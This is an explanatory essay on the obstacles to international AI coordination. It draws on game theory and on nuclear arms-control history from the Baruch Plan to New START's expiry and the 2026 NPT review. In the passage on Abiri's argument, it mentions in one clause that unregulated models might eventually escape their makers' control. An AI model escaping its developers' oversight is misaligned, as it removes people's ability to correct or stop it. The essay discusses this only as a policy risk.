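# Why international coordination on AI struggles: rivalry between states, malicious actors and the record of past agreements

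## Why states that would gain from common rules may still fail to agree

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt by governments, companies and international bodies to agree on common rules for building and using AI. Much of it concerns weapons, finance and the most advanced models. Diplomats have spent years discussing limits on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Financial supervisors face AI-assisted fraud and theft, and the risk that trouble in one country's banks will spread to another's. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

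Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that national law can address only part of the problem, because the effects of AI cross borders and the firms that develop it work under several jurisdictions at once. They add that a state with lighter rules may gain a competitive edge, which tempts others to loosen theirs, so a common minimum could serve everyone. Most governments say they want something like this, but few binding rules exist. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes the international response as "fragmented, unevenly representative, and overwhelmingly non-binding".

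Chesterman also objects to asking what "we" should do about AI, because the parties hold different kinds of power. States control markets, infrastructure and, through law, the companies. A few private companies decide which frontier systems to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. Several states and some companies are strong enough to act on their own and to block others, which political scientists call a multipolar world.

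### Disagreement, fear and malice

Talks on common rules can fail because the parties want different things. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces such a split back to the internet, where the United States favoured a market-driven order, the European Union a rights-driven one and China a state-driven one. Their AI laws differ in the same way. The European Union wrote its AI Act to protect fundamental rights, among other aims, while China's 2023 rules on generative AI restrict chatbot content that the state regards as subversive. Better inspection would not resolve this disagreement, since neither side suspects the other of hiding anything. A state that disagrees strongly enough may become a hold-out, openly using its right to refuse to join an agreement or to block its adoption.

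Fear of being cheated is a separate obstacle, and it can keep governments from agreeing even when they want the same rule. Each may prefer that everyone follow the rule, yet hesitate to go first or to trust the others' promises. Most of the theory below deals with this case.

Another obstacle is malicious actors, parties that seek to profit from harm. They include a government that signs a rule and secretly breaks it, a state outside the agreement that gains from what the agreement forbids, and a criminal or armed group that no treaty addresses. Inspectors may catch the government that cheats, and other governments can press the outside state to stop or offer it reasons to. Against a criminal group, governments need police work and ways to keep dangerous tools out of its hands. AI makes malicious actors harder to identify because it is a dual-use technology, one that serves both civilian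 and military, or both harmless and harmful, purposes. A data centre full of chips looks much the same whether its owner is training a translation system or a weapon.

### The security dilemma and two games

The classic account of fear between states is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). It starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to make and enforce law. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. This is known as the security dilemma. Jervis's example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

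Two simple games make the logic more exact. In both, each side chooses either restraint or an alternative such as arming, racing ahead or breaking a rule. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one side; only their relative size matters.

| Outcome for one side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats or arms, the other restrains | 5 (T) | 3 |
| Both restrain | 3 (R) | 4 |
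| Both cheat or arm | 1 (P) | 2 |
| It restrains, the other cheats or arms | 0 (S) | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story of two prisoners, questioned separately, who each gain by accusing the other. In the game, a player who cheats receives 5 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. Two players who reason this way both cheat and receive 1 each, although they would have received 3 each if both had shown restraint. Good intentions do not help much, so the players need a way to change the payoffs or make each side's restraint conditional on the other's.

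In the assurance game, each side prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome. Jervis called it by an older name, the Stag Hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Although every hunter prefers the stag, one may still leave because he doubts that another understands the plan, can resist a passing rabbit, or trusts the remaining hunters. Voicing this doubt makes matters worse because it gives the others a reason to leave first.

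Whether governments can agree depends heavily on which game they are playing. If one state could dominate the rest by being the only one with a powerful AI system, they face something like a prisoner's dilemma. If the system would also endanger its owner, a race is closer to an assurance game, and reassurance might be enough to secure cooperation. Jervis applied both games to arms, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) retains both in a survey of coordination failures that extends to AI. However, a 1983 article, *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that the two games are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences people ascribe to it. Nobody has measured these payoffs for real governments, so the calculations that follow are best read as showing the direction of each factor's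 effect.

### Repeated play and the speed of detection

States deal with each other repeatedly, which changes the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains that in a repeated game, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Whether the threat of punishment works depends on how much the players care about the future and how soon the punishment arrives.

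Let d be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. A d of 0.8 means that a gain next year counts for 80% of the same gain today. Let k be the number of rounds before the others answer cheating, and suppose that after this both sides cheat for good. A government that keeps the agreement receives R in every round. One that breaks it receives T for k rounds and P in every round after that. Adding up the two streams, with each later round discounted by d, gives

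R/(1 − d) for restraint, and T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d) + P·d^k/(1 − d) for cheating.

Multiply both by (1 − d), and restraint is at least as good when R ≥ T − d^k(T − P). Rearranged, the condition is

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. The middle column of the table shows the lowest d at which restraint holds. The last column repeats the calculation with mutual restraint worth only 2, a case explained below.

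| Rounds before the others respond (k) | Lowest d when R = 3 | Lowest d when R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

If each round lasts a year, a government whose d is 0.8 keeps the agreement when cheating would be discovered within two years but breaks it when discovery would take four, even though its aims are the same in both cases. This is why negotiators care so much about verification, the ways parties check one another's compliance, such as the on-site inspections used in nuclear arms control. Verification reduces k, the number of rounds before cheating is discovered, while domestic politics can lower d. Jervis pointed out that leaders cannot bind their successors, and a government that expects a rival's next leader to abandon the deal gives less weight to its future benefits.

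Detection can also be uncertain. Dasdan proved a general condition for cooperation when each departure raises an alarm with some fixed probability and the first alarm ends cooperation for good. With certain detection, his condition gives the same threshold as the k = 1 row. With the payoffs above, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.67 if each round of cheating has an even chance of raising the alarm, and to 0.80 if the chance is one in four. His proof assumes that there are no false alarms. That assumption looks fragile when malicious actors are present, since a criminal group's cyberattack can resemble a government's, and a single mistaken accusation would end cooperation permanently. Dasdan does not measure the discount factor or the chance of detection for AI, and he presents the idea that cooperation on AI fails this test as a hypothesis.

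Outsiders also damage an agreement by reducing the value of mutual restraint. Suppose a state or group that ignores the rules causes enough harm to cut that value from 3 to 2, and nothing else changes. The threshold for d at k = 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Two governments that trusted each other may then stop cooperating because keeping the rule achieves less, even though neither has given the other new cause for suspicion.

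In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) describes a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player does better by staying out of an agreement, but a large enough group gains from restraint even if everyone else rides free. How large the group must be depends on the problem. If whalers want a lighthouse, enough of them can share the cost and still benefit, however many others use the light. If they want to preserve whales, restraint becomes pointless for any group of them once enough others keep whaling freely. Some AI rules are like the lighthouse, since a few countries that agree on how to test models for defects benefit from the tests whether or not others join. A ban on a cheap weapon that outsiders can build and sell is more like the effort to preserve whales.

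### Trust among several rivals

The formula for repeated play does not include S, the payoff from being exploited, because each side assumes the other will cooperate and considers only whether it would gain by cheating. Governments are seldom that sure of one another. When they are in doubt, it matters a good deal how much a state would lose by restraining itself alone, as the assurance game shows.

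In the first table, a state's payoff is 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for arming while the others restrain, 2 for mutual arming and 0 for restraint that is not returned. Let p be the chance that all the rivals restrain, and assume for simplicity that a single armed rival does as much damage as several. The average payoff is then 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for arming. Restraint is the better choice only if p is more than two-thirds.

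That seems an easy test to pass against one rival. A government that is 90% confident in its rival expects 3.6 from restraint and 2.9 from arming. If it faces four rivals, each trusted at 90% and each deciding independently, the chance that all four restrain is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Restraint is then worth slightly less than arming, at 2.62 against 2.66. The change comes entirely from the number of rivals, since no state in this example wants to arm and none has become less trustworthy. This is one reason why reassurance is harder in a multipolar world than in a world of two powers. The result depends partly on the rivals deciding independently. If all four take their lead from the same great power, the chance that they all restrain could stay close to 90%.

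A government can restrain itself with less confidence in its rivals if being exploited would do it less harm. If unreturned restraint is worth 1 instead of 0, the required confidence drops from two-thirds to one-half, and a government could show restraint towards as many as six independent rivals, each trusted at 90%. Jervis likewise thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, he noted, Britain was an island and safe enough to let a troublemaker on the Continent reveal his intentions before acting. Austria had strong powers on every side and might be in grave danger if it waited, so it interfered early in its neighbours' affairs and thereby threatened them.

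Schelling had earlier looked at the fear that a rival might attack without good reason. In a game from *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gave each of two players a payoff of 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one and 0 if both strike at once. Both therefore prefer peace. He then added a known probability that a player attacks anyway, through irrationality, accident or a preference that the other side has misread. At 20% for each player, both still choose to hold back, because holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40. If the probability passes 50% for either player, the other does better by attacking. The first player can see this, so both attack. In this game, mutual fear therefore has no effect on the players' choices until the probability passes 50% for one of them, when war becomes certain rather than gradually more likely.

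The result depends on both players knowing the probabilities. When Schelling let them act from nervousness instead of calculation, each side's fear did increase the other's step by step. In both versions, one unreliable party can destroy a peace that everyone prefers, and a party can sometimes help itself by becoming less dangerous. Schelling advised a state to visibly reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even to pay for its rival's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Jervis recommended breaking a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side sees how the other behaves before it has much to lose.

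### Do leaders misjudge the payoffs?

A serious objection to this reasoning is that leaders have the payoffs wrong, and see a race where they would lose little by restraint. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes this argument about AI. He describes a belief he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and finds it among both officials and firms. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

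According to Abiri, the belief rests on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead lasts, but the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that dropping rules speeds up innovation, but clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is that speed improves security on balance, but unregulated models would help first with information warfare and later with biological weapons, and might eventually escape their makers' control. If he is right, T is much smaller than leaders suppose. If T falls from 5 to 3.5 in the repeated game, the threshold for d at k = 1 falls from 0.50 to 0.20. If T falls below 3, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

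Governments have made this kind of mistake. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the cases in which only Britain built, only Russia built, and both built, but omitted the case in which neither did, and concluded that Britain should build. In 1949 Secretary of State Acheson told the Senate that only a guilty nation could feel threatened by the NATO treaty, which ruled out the possibility that the Soviet Union might simply be afraid.

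States can be wrong about the need to race and still race, because governments, as Jervis stressed, act on the danger they feel. A state that corrects its own view still faces rivals that have not corrected theirs. States can also underestimate danger. British leaders who had learned from the First World War to fear needless spirals treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and Jervis thought the resulting policy helped to destroy Europe. Abiri's evidence has gaps, too. Much of the research he relies on about regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, as he acknowledges. Fast imitation can also be a reason not to pause, because a leader whose rivals are months behind can lose its place by pausing for months. His argument seems strongest for ordinary safety rules, such as testing models and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which a country can adopt alone without giving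 up much. It is weaker for limits on capability itself, because a state that stops training larger models while others continue gives up a real advantage and can reasonably fear being exploited.

### Binding rules, non-binding rules and the regime complex

Rules between states can be binding legal obligations, usually in a treaty, or non-binding pledges, principles or standards. Lawyers call the first kind hard law and the second soft law, and Tallberg and colleagues treat the two as ends of a scale. The recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted in 2021 is at the soft end.

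In an assurance game, even a pledge may help, because a public promise gives the other states some reason to expect restraint and needs no enforcement once everyone believes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a pledge does not change the temptation to cheat. A treaty does not remove that temptation either, since no world government punishes states that break treaties. A treaty helps to the extent that it brings inspectors, deadlines and agreed penalties, which shorten k or reduce the gain from cheating. Without them, it may achieve little more than a declaration. Neither pledges nor treaties bind criminal groups, though states can promise each other to pursue such groups at home.

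For AI, non-binding rules have mostly come before binding ones. The Carnegie Endowment paper attributes this to the slowness of treaty-making, and judged treaties impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. It expected pledges and principles to accumulate in many bodies instead, and to become law in some places. The result is a regime complex, a set of overlapping international bodies and rules on one subject, with none in charge of the rest. Climate policy works this way, through UN treaties, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks, and coalitions of cities and of companies, whereas trade has the World Trade Organization at its centre.

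The arrangement lets a small group act without waiting for everyone, which suits problems of the lighthouse kind, and it lets different bodies admit different members, including firms. But it also leaves gaps and allows a dissatisfied state to go forum shopping, either by turning to whichever body suits it or by setting up a rival. Membership is also uneven. The UN estimated in 2024 that about a hundred states belonged to none of the seven main AI initiatives. Chesterman considers the hopeful view of regime complexes very optimistic at a time when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest. He thinks the design of institutions cannot be separated from the distribution of power, and that the states and companies able to build stronger institutions may see little to gain from using their power for a common end.

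## Nuclear weapons from the Baruch Plan to the end of New START

Rival governments have bargained over nuclear technology for eighty years. The technology has always been dual-use, because the process that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. The United States proposed the most ambitious scheme in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic weapons. Later agreements were less ambitious, and some of them lasted for decades.

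### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the Baruch Plan to a report that a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer prepared for the State Department in March 1946. The group thought inspectors alone could not stop a government from misusing its own plants, so it proposed transferring the dangerous work to a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own all the raw material for bombs, from the mine onwards, and have a monopoly on every activity with a military use. States could keep power stations and civilian research under its licence. The authority would spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one state broke the agreement and the arrangement collapsed, no other state would be far behind.

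The financier Bernard Baruch, President Truman's appointee to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version in June. Baruch left mining and refining to private industry and had the authority own only the most dangerous activities. He also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack. Under his plan, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have lost the power to veto its decisions on atomic matters.

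The order of the plan's steps did as much harm as the veto. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed nothing comparable. The United States would hand its bombs to the authority only at the end, and the report Baruch built on set no date for it to stop making them. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could leave after the early stages having learned a good deal and given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

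Soviet officials saw the same problem. *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs while everyone else submitted to control. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, so a Soviet adviser expected any controlling body to be American in practice. Inspectors would also learn where Soviet plants were, which could help an attacker. The fear of attack had some basis, since several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

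Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within days with a plan that reversed the Baruch Plan's order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty's entry into force, each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Under his plan, the United States would have disarmed first, with little assurance about what the Soviet Union was building. Jervis's advice to break a large bargain into small steps was hard to apply because only the United States had bombs, so almost any first step would have exposed one side more than the other.

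In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a rejection. Baruch had spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, but critics pointed out that it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council's rules were.

Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The two countries together had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. As Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, historians know less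 about Soviet decisions than American ones, so the judgement that Stalin would have refused any plan is less certain than the account of this plan's flaws.

### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The next success was a narrower agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries can detect them from a distance. In the early 1960s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had discussed banning all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can resemble an earthquake, and by early 1963 the United States wanted seven visits a year to suspicious sites, while the Soviet Union offered two or three. The three governments therefore left underground tests out of the treaty.

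The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 held because it did not require any party to admit inspectors. It also barely constrained the parties, since they moved their tests underground and continued to develop weapons. France and China did not join, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union also reduced the danger of misunderstanding without limiting weapons, through a hotline in 1963 and the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

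In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. Today there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The main legal barrier to a tenth nuclear-armed state is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the first five on the list) keep their weapons, but they must not help others to get them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. About 190 states belong, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

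The two superpowers backed the treaty because each could by then destroy the other and neither wanted more countries to have that power. For many other states, the choice resembled an assurance game. A government that would rather go without the bomb than live beside a neighbour that has one can forgo building it if it trusts the neighbour to do the same, and inspections provide some of that trust.

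It is unclear how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty explains why there are nine nuclear-armed states rather than Kennedy's 25. Kennedy was describing a possibility, and bombs proved expensive. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build them, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that might have led to them. But the treaty gave such pressure a legal basis, and it has remained in force while several states changed their minds about nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty's promise of disarmament has a weaker record because it has no deadline and no inspections to verify it.

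### How inspectors check nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Its system, which it calls safeguards, works much like a financial audit. A state first gives the agency a list of its nuclear material and the design of each plant that holds any. Plant operators then record everything that enters and leaves, and the government sends regular reports to the agency. For each accounting area and period, inspectors calculate

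material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (closing stock + shipments).

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check states' declarations of nuclear material on site by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation and sending samples to laboratories. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has moved the material. If the agency's board concludes that a state has broken its obligations, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council.

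The agency aims to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it defines as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If the material could be made into a weapon fairly quickly, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month. In terms of the previous section's repeated game, it is trying to keep k, the delay before others respond to cheating, shorter than the time a cheater needs to make a bomb.

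Measurement error limits what an audit can show. If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its operators can measure the flow to within 1%, the normal uncertainty is 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the agency wants to detect. Inspectors at such plants supplement the annual balance with cameras, seals and more frequent accounting.

The system had a larger gap before 1991, when inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that it had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb by several methods, in undeclared plants and in buildings at Tuwaitha that earlier inspectors had not entered.

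The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that adds to a state's basic obligations. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle, factories that make parts for enrichment centrifuges, and some exports. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two. They can wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal whether anyone has enriched uranium nearby. These measures are meant to find undeclared activities as well as material missing from the accounts. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. The protocol also lets governments cover equipment or restrict routes to protect military and commercial secrets, which limits what inspectors can see.

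### North Korea, a determined cheater

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) detected a violation in North Korea, but the country built the bomb anyway. It joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed inspections until 1992, when it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's laboratories analysed samples and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and probably had more than it had declared. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

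A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed. The country expelled the inspectors that December and in January 2003 declared that it had left the NPT, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

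Quick detection deters a government from cheating only if the response would leave it worse off than compliance. In the repeated game, a government that expects a payoff of 1 after detection needs a d of at least 0.50 to keep the agreement. If it expects 2.5, the threshold rises to 0.80, and if it expects at least 3, the payoff from mutual restraint, no amount of patience is enough. North Korea's leaders seem to have been close to this last case. They feared the regime would not survive without a bomb, their artillery could hit Seoul if anyone attacked, and China did not want the state to collapse. Sanctions made the country poorer but did not remove the government.

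North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT showed that a malicious actor can use membership to obtain civilian technology and then leave when inspectors get close to uncovering a weapons program. No other state has withdrawn, so the exit did not start the rush of withdrawals that many feared.

### Why arms control is so rare

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals in a separate series of treaties. The early treaties relied on satellites to check compliance, and the later ones added on-site inspections.

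| Treaty | Main limit | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Number of launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other intelligence | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, on-site inspections and permanent monitors at one plant in each country | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of a violation |
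| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads each, under agreed counting rules | Satellites, exchanges of data and on-site inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Satellites, exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year | Expired in February 2026 |

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is now about 12,000, of which the United States and Russia hold nearly nine-tenths. The treaties account for only part of this decline, because the Cold War ended during the same years and both governments made cuts that no treaty required. Still, the two hostile states had allowed each other's officers to count warheads at their missile bases, which would have been hard to imagine in 1946.

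Such agreements remain exceptions. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom negotiate arms limits when they could usually reach the same balance of power that way and save the cost of the weapons. They think the common explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a state can let in enough inspectors to prove that it is not cheating. They therefore also ask why states so often refuse inspections.

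In their model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. Secret arming costs the first state c in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ. Let G be how much better off the cheater would be newly armed than caught and punished. Let S be the value that the deal saves both sides compared with its collapse, which is also the most the monitoring state can offer for good behaviour. With d again as the weight on the next period, a deal is possible only if

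d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − c.

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, either because it succeeds in arming and this becomes visible or because the other state catches it first. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Faster or more decisive weapons raise the gain, so τ has to be higher. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less when the other side already has many.

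Sometimes satellites and spies make τ high enough. When they don't, the state must open itself to inspection. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether the state was cheating, some level of openness would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But inspectors also see where the air defences are, how well the factories work and how the leader's guards change shifts. Past a certain level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by using this knowledge in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the deal. Suppose the monitoring state needs a 60% chance of detecting violations to feel reassured, but any inspections that detect more than 40% would reveal too many targets. No arrangement then satisfies both sides, even if neither intends to cheat.

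The two requirements clash more at some inspection sites than at others. Plants that make bomb material are large, few in number and slow to produce it, and many hold no other military secrets. But a government could quickly assemble the material into weapons at any of many military bases. This helps explain why inspectors applying IAEA safeguards track uranium and plutonium and do not search military bases for bombs. Coe and Vaynman explain the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in the same way. It provided close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants, but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

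The oldest evidence comes from the years between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could watch. They never limited armies and air forces, because civilian factories and reservists could quickly turn to war and only inspectors could tell civilian from military use. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have exposed its shortage of supplies, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

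Cold War negotiations followed a similar pattern. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar idea succeeded as SALT I once satellites had improved. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and mobile, so satellites alone could not monitor them. The United States first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then realised it could not accept Soviet officers in its most sensitive factories. Negotiators later settled on permanent inspection of a single missile plant on each side. American engineers devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

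Iraq after 1991 is the starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. It most resisted visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American leaders took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons.

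Coe and Vaynman note that these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. They also chose the cases themselves and had few internal Soviet documents. In the INF case, better procedures helped, but Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals were using secrecy to hide incompetence. If that change of outlook could turn a severe danger into a mild one, political relations may have affected the fear of inspection as much as inspection affected relations.

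Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to protect their joint dominance against challenges from other states. On that view, they signed treaties when they shared an interest in doing so, and inspection was secondary. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise thinks scholars should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce a deal. Coe and Vaynman's theory seems to explain which weapons a treaty covers and how the parties check compliance better than it explains when rivals will negotiate.

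### After New START

New START's last years fit both explanations. The two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. President Putin complained that Western countries wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites while helping Ukraine strike the bases of Russia's long-range bombers, which is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe.

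New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments had not tried to negotiate a successor. Putin had offered to keep respecting the central limits while they worked out a new agreement, but President Trump declined, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control. Fear of inspectors does not explain that refusal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives.

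Arms limits are harder to agree on among three states than between two, which can both accept equal numbers. China has only several hundred warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, and has long demanded that they make deep cuts first. Some American strategists think the United States must be able to deter both rivals at once. If three states with arsenals a, b and c each insisted on matching the other two combined, they would need a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c and c ≥ a + b. Adding the first two conditions gives c ≤ 0, and the other pairs give the same result for a and b, so only complete disarmament would satisfy all three. Real governments may settle for less than matching both rivals, but there are still fewer agreements that all sides consider safe when more than two powers are involved.

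The NPT's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 for their five-yearly review and failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The conference decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* judges that an early draft circulated by the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, brought the members remarkably close to agreement. The final obstacle was apparently an American demand for wording on Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026).

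Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional dispute blocked each of the three conferences, and concludes that the conferences should not focus on such disputes. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to discuss disarmament seriously. Both explanations can be true, because a dispute over one paragraph can block a document more easily when most members already feel cheated of their side of the bargain. The treaty and the inspections it requires remain in force. But Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime", and members that doubt the bargain have less reason to accept stricter checks.

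On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting between leaders of the largest nuclear powers. They agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but they set out no steps towards limits. Xi's statement omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first, which may matter if talks begin. The five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 that has not led to any weapons reductions, so agreeing to another is modest evidence of change.

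### What the nuclear case can teach about AI

Writers on AI draw on nuclear history more often than on most other precedents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons from it. Some study the 1940s, when scientists foresaw a dangerous technology before it existed. Others borrow ideas about deterrence and arms races, use treaties and international bodies as models (including for an "IAEA for AI"), or adapt nuclear power safety rules to AI companies.

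The lessons drawn from nuclear history are often about failure. One study in the review notes that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, and infers that an AI laboratory could not rely on secrecy to give it much time for safety work before rivals caught up. Another concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. It adds that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would be.

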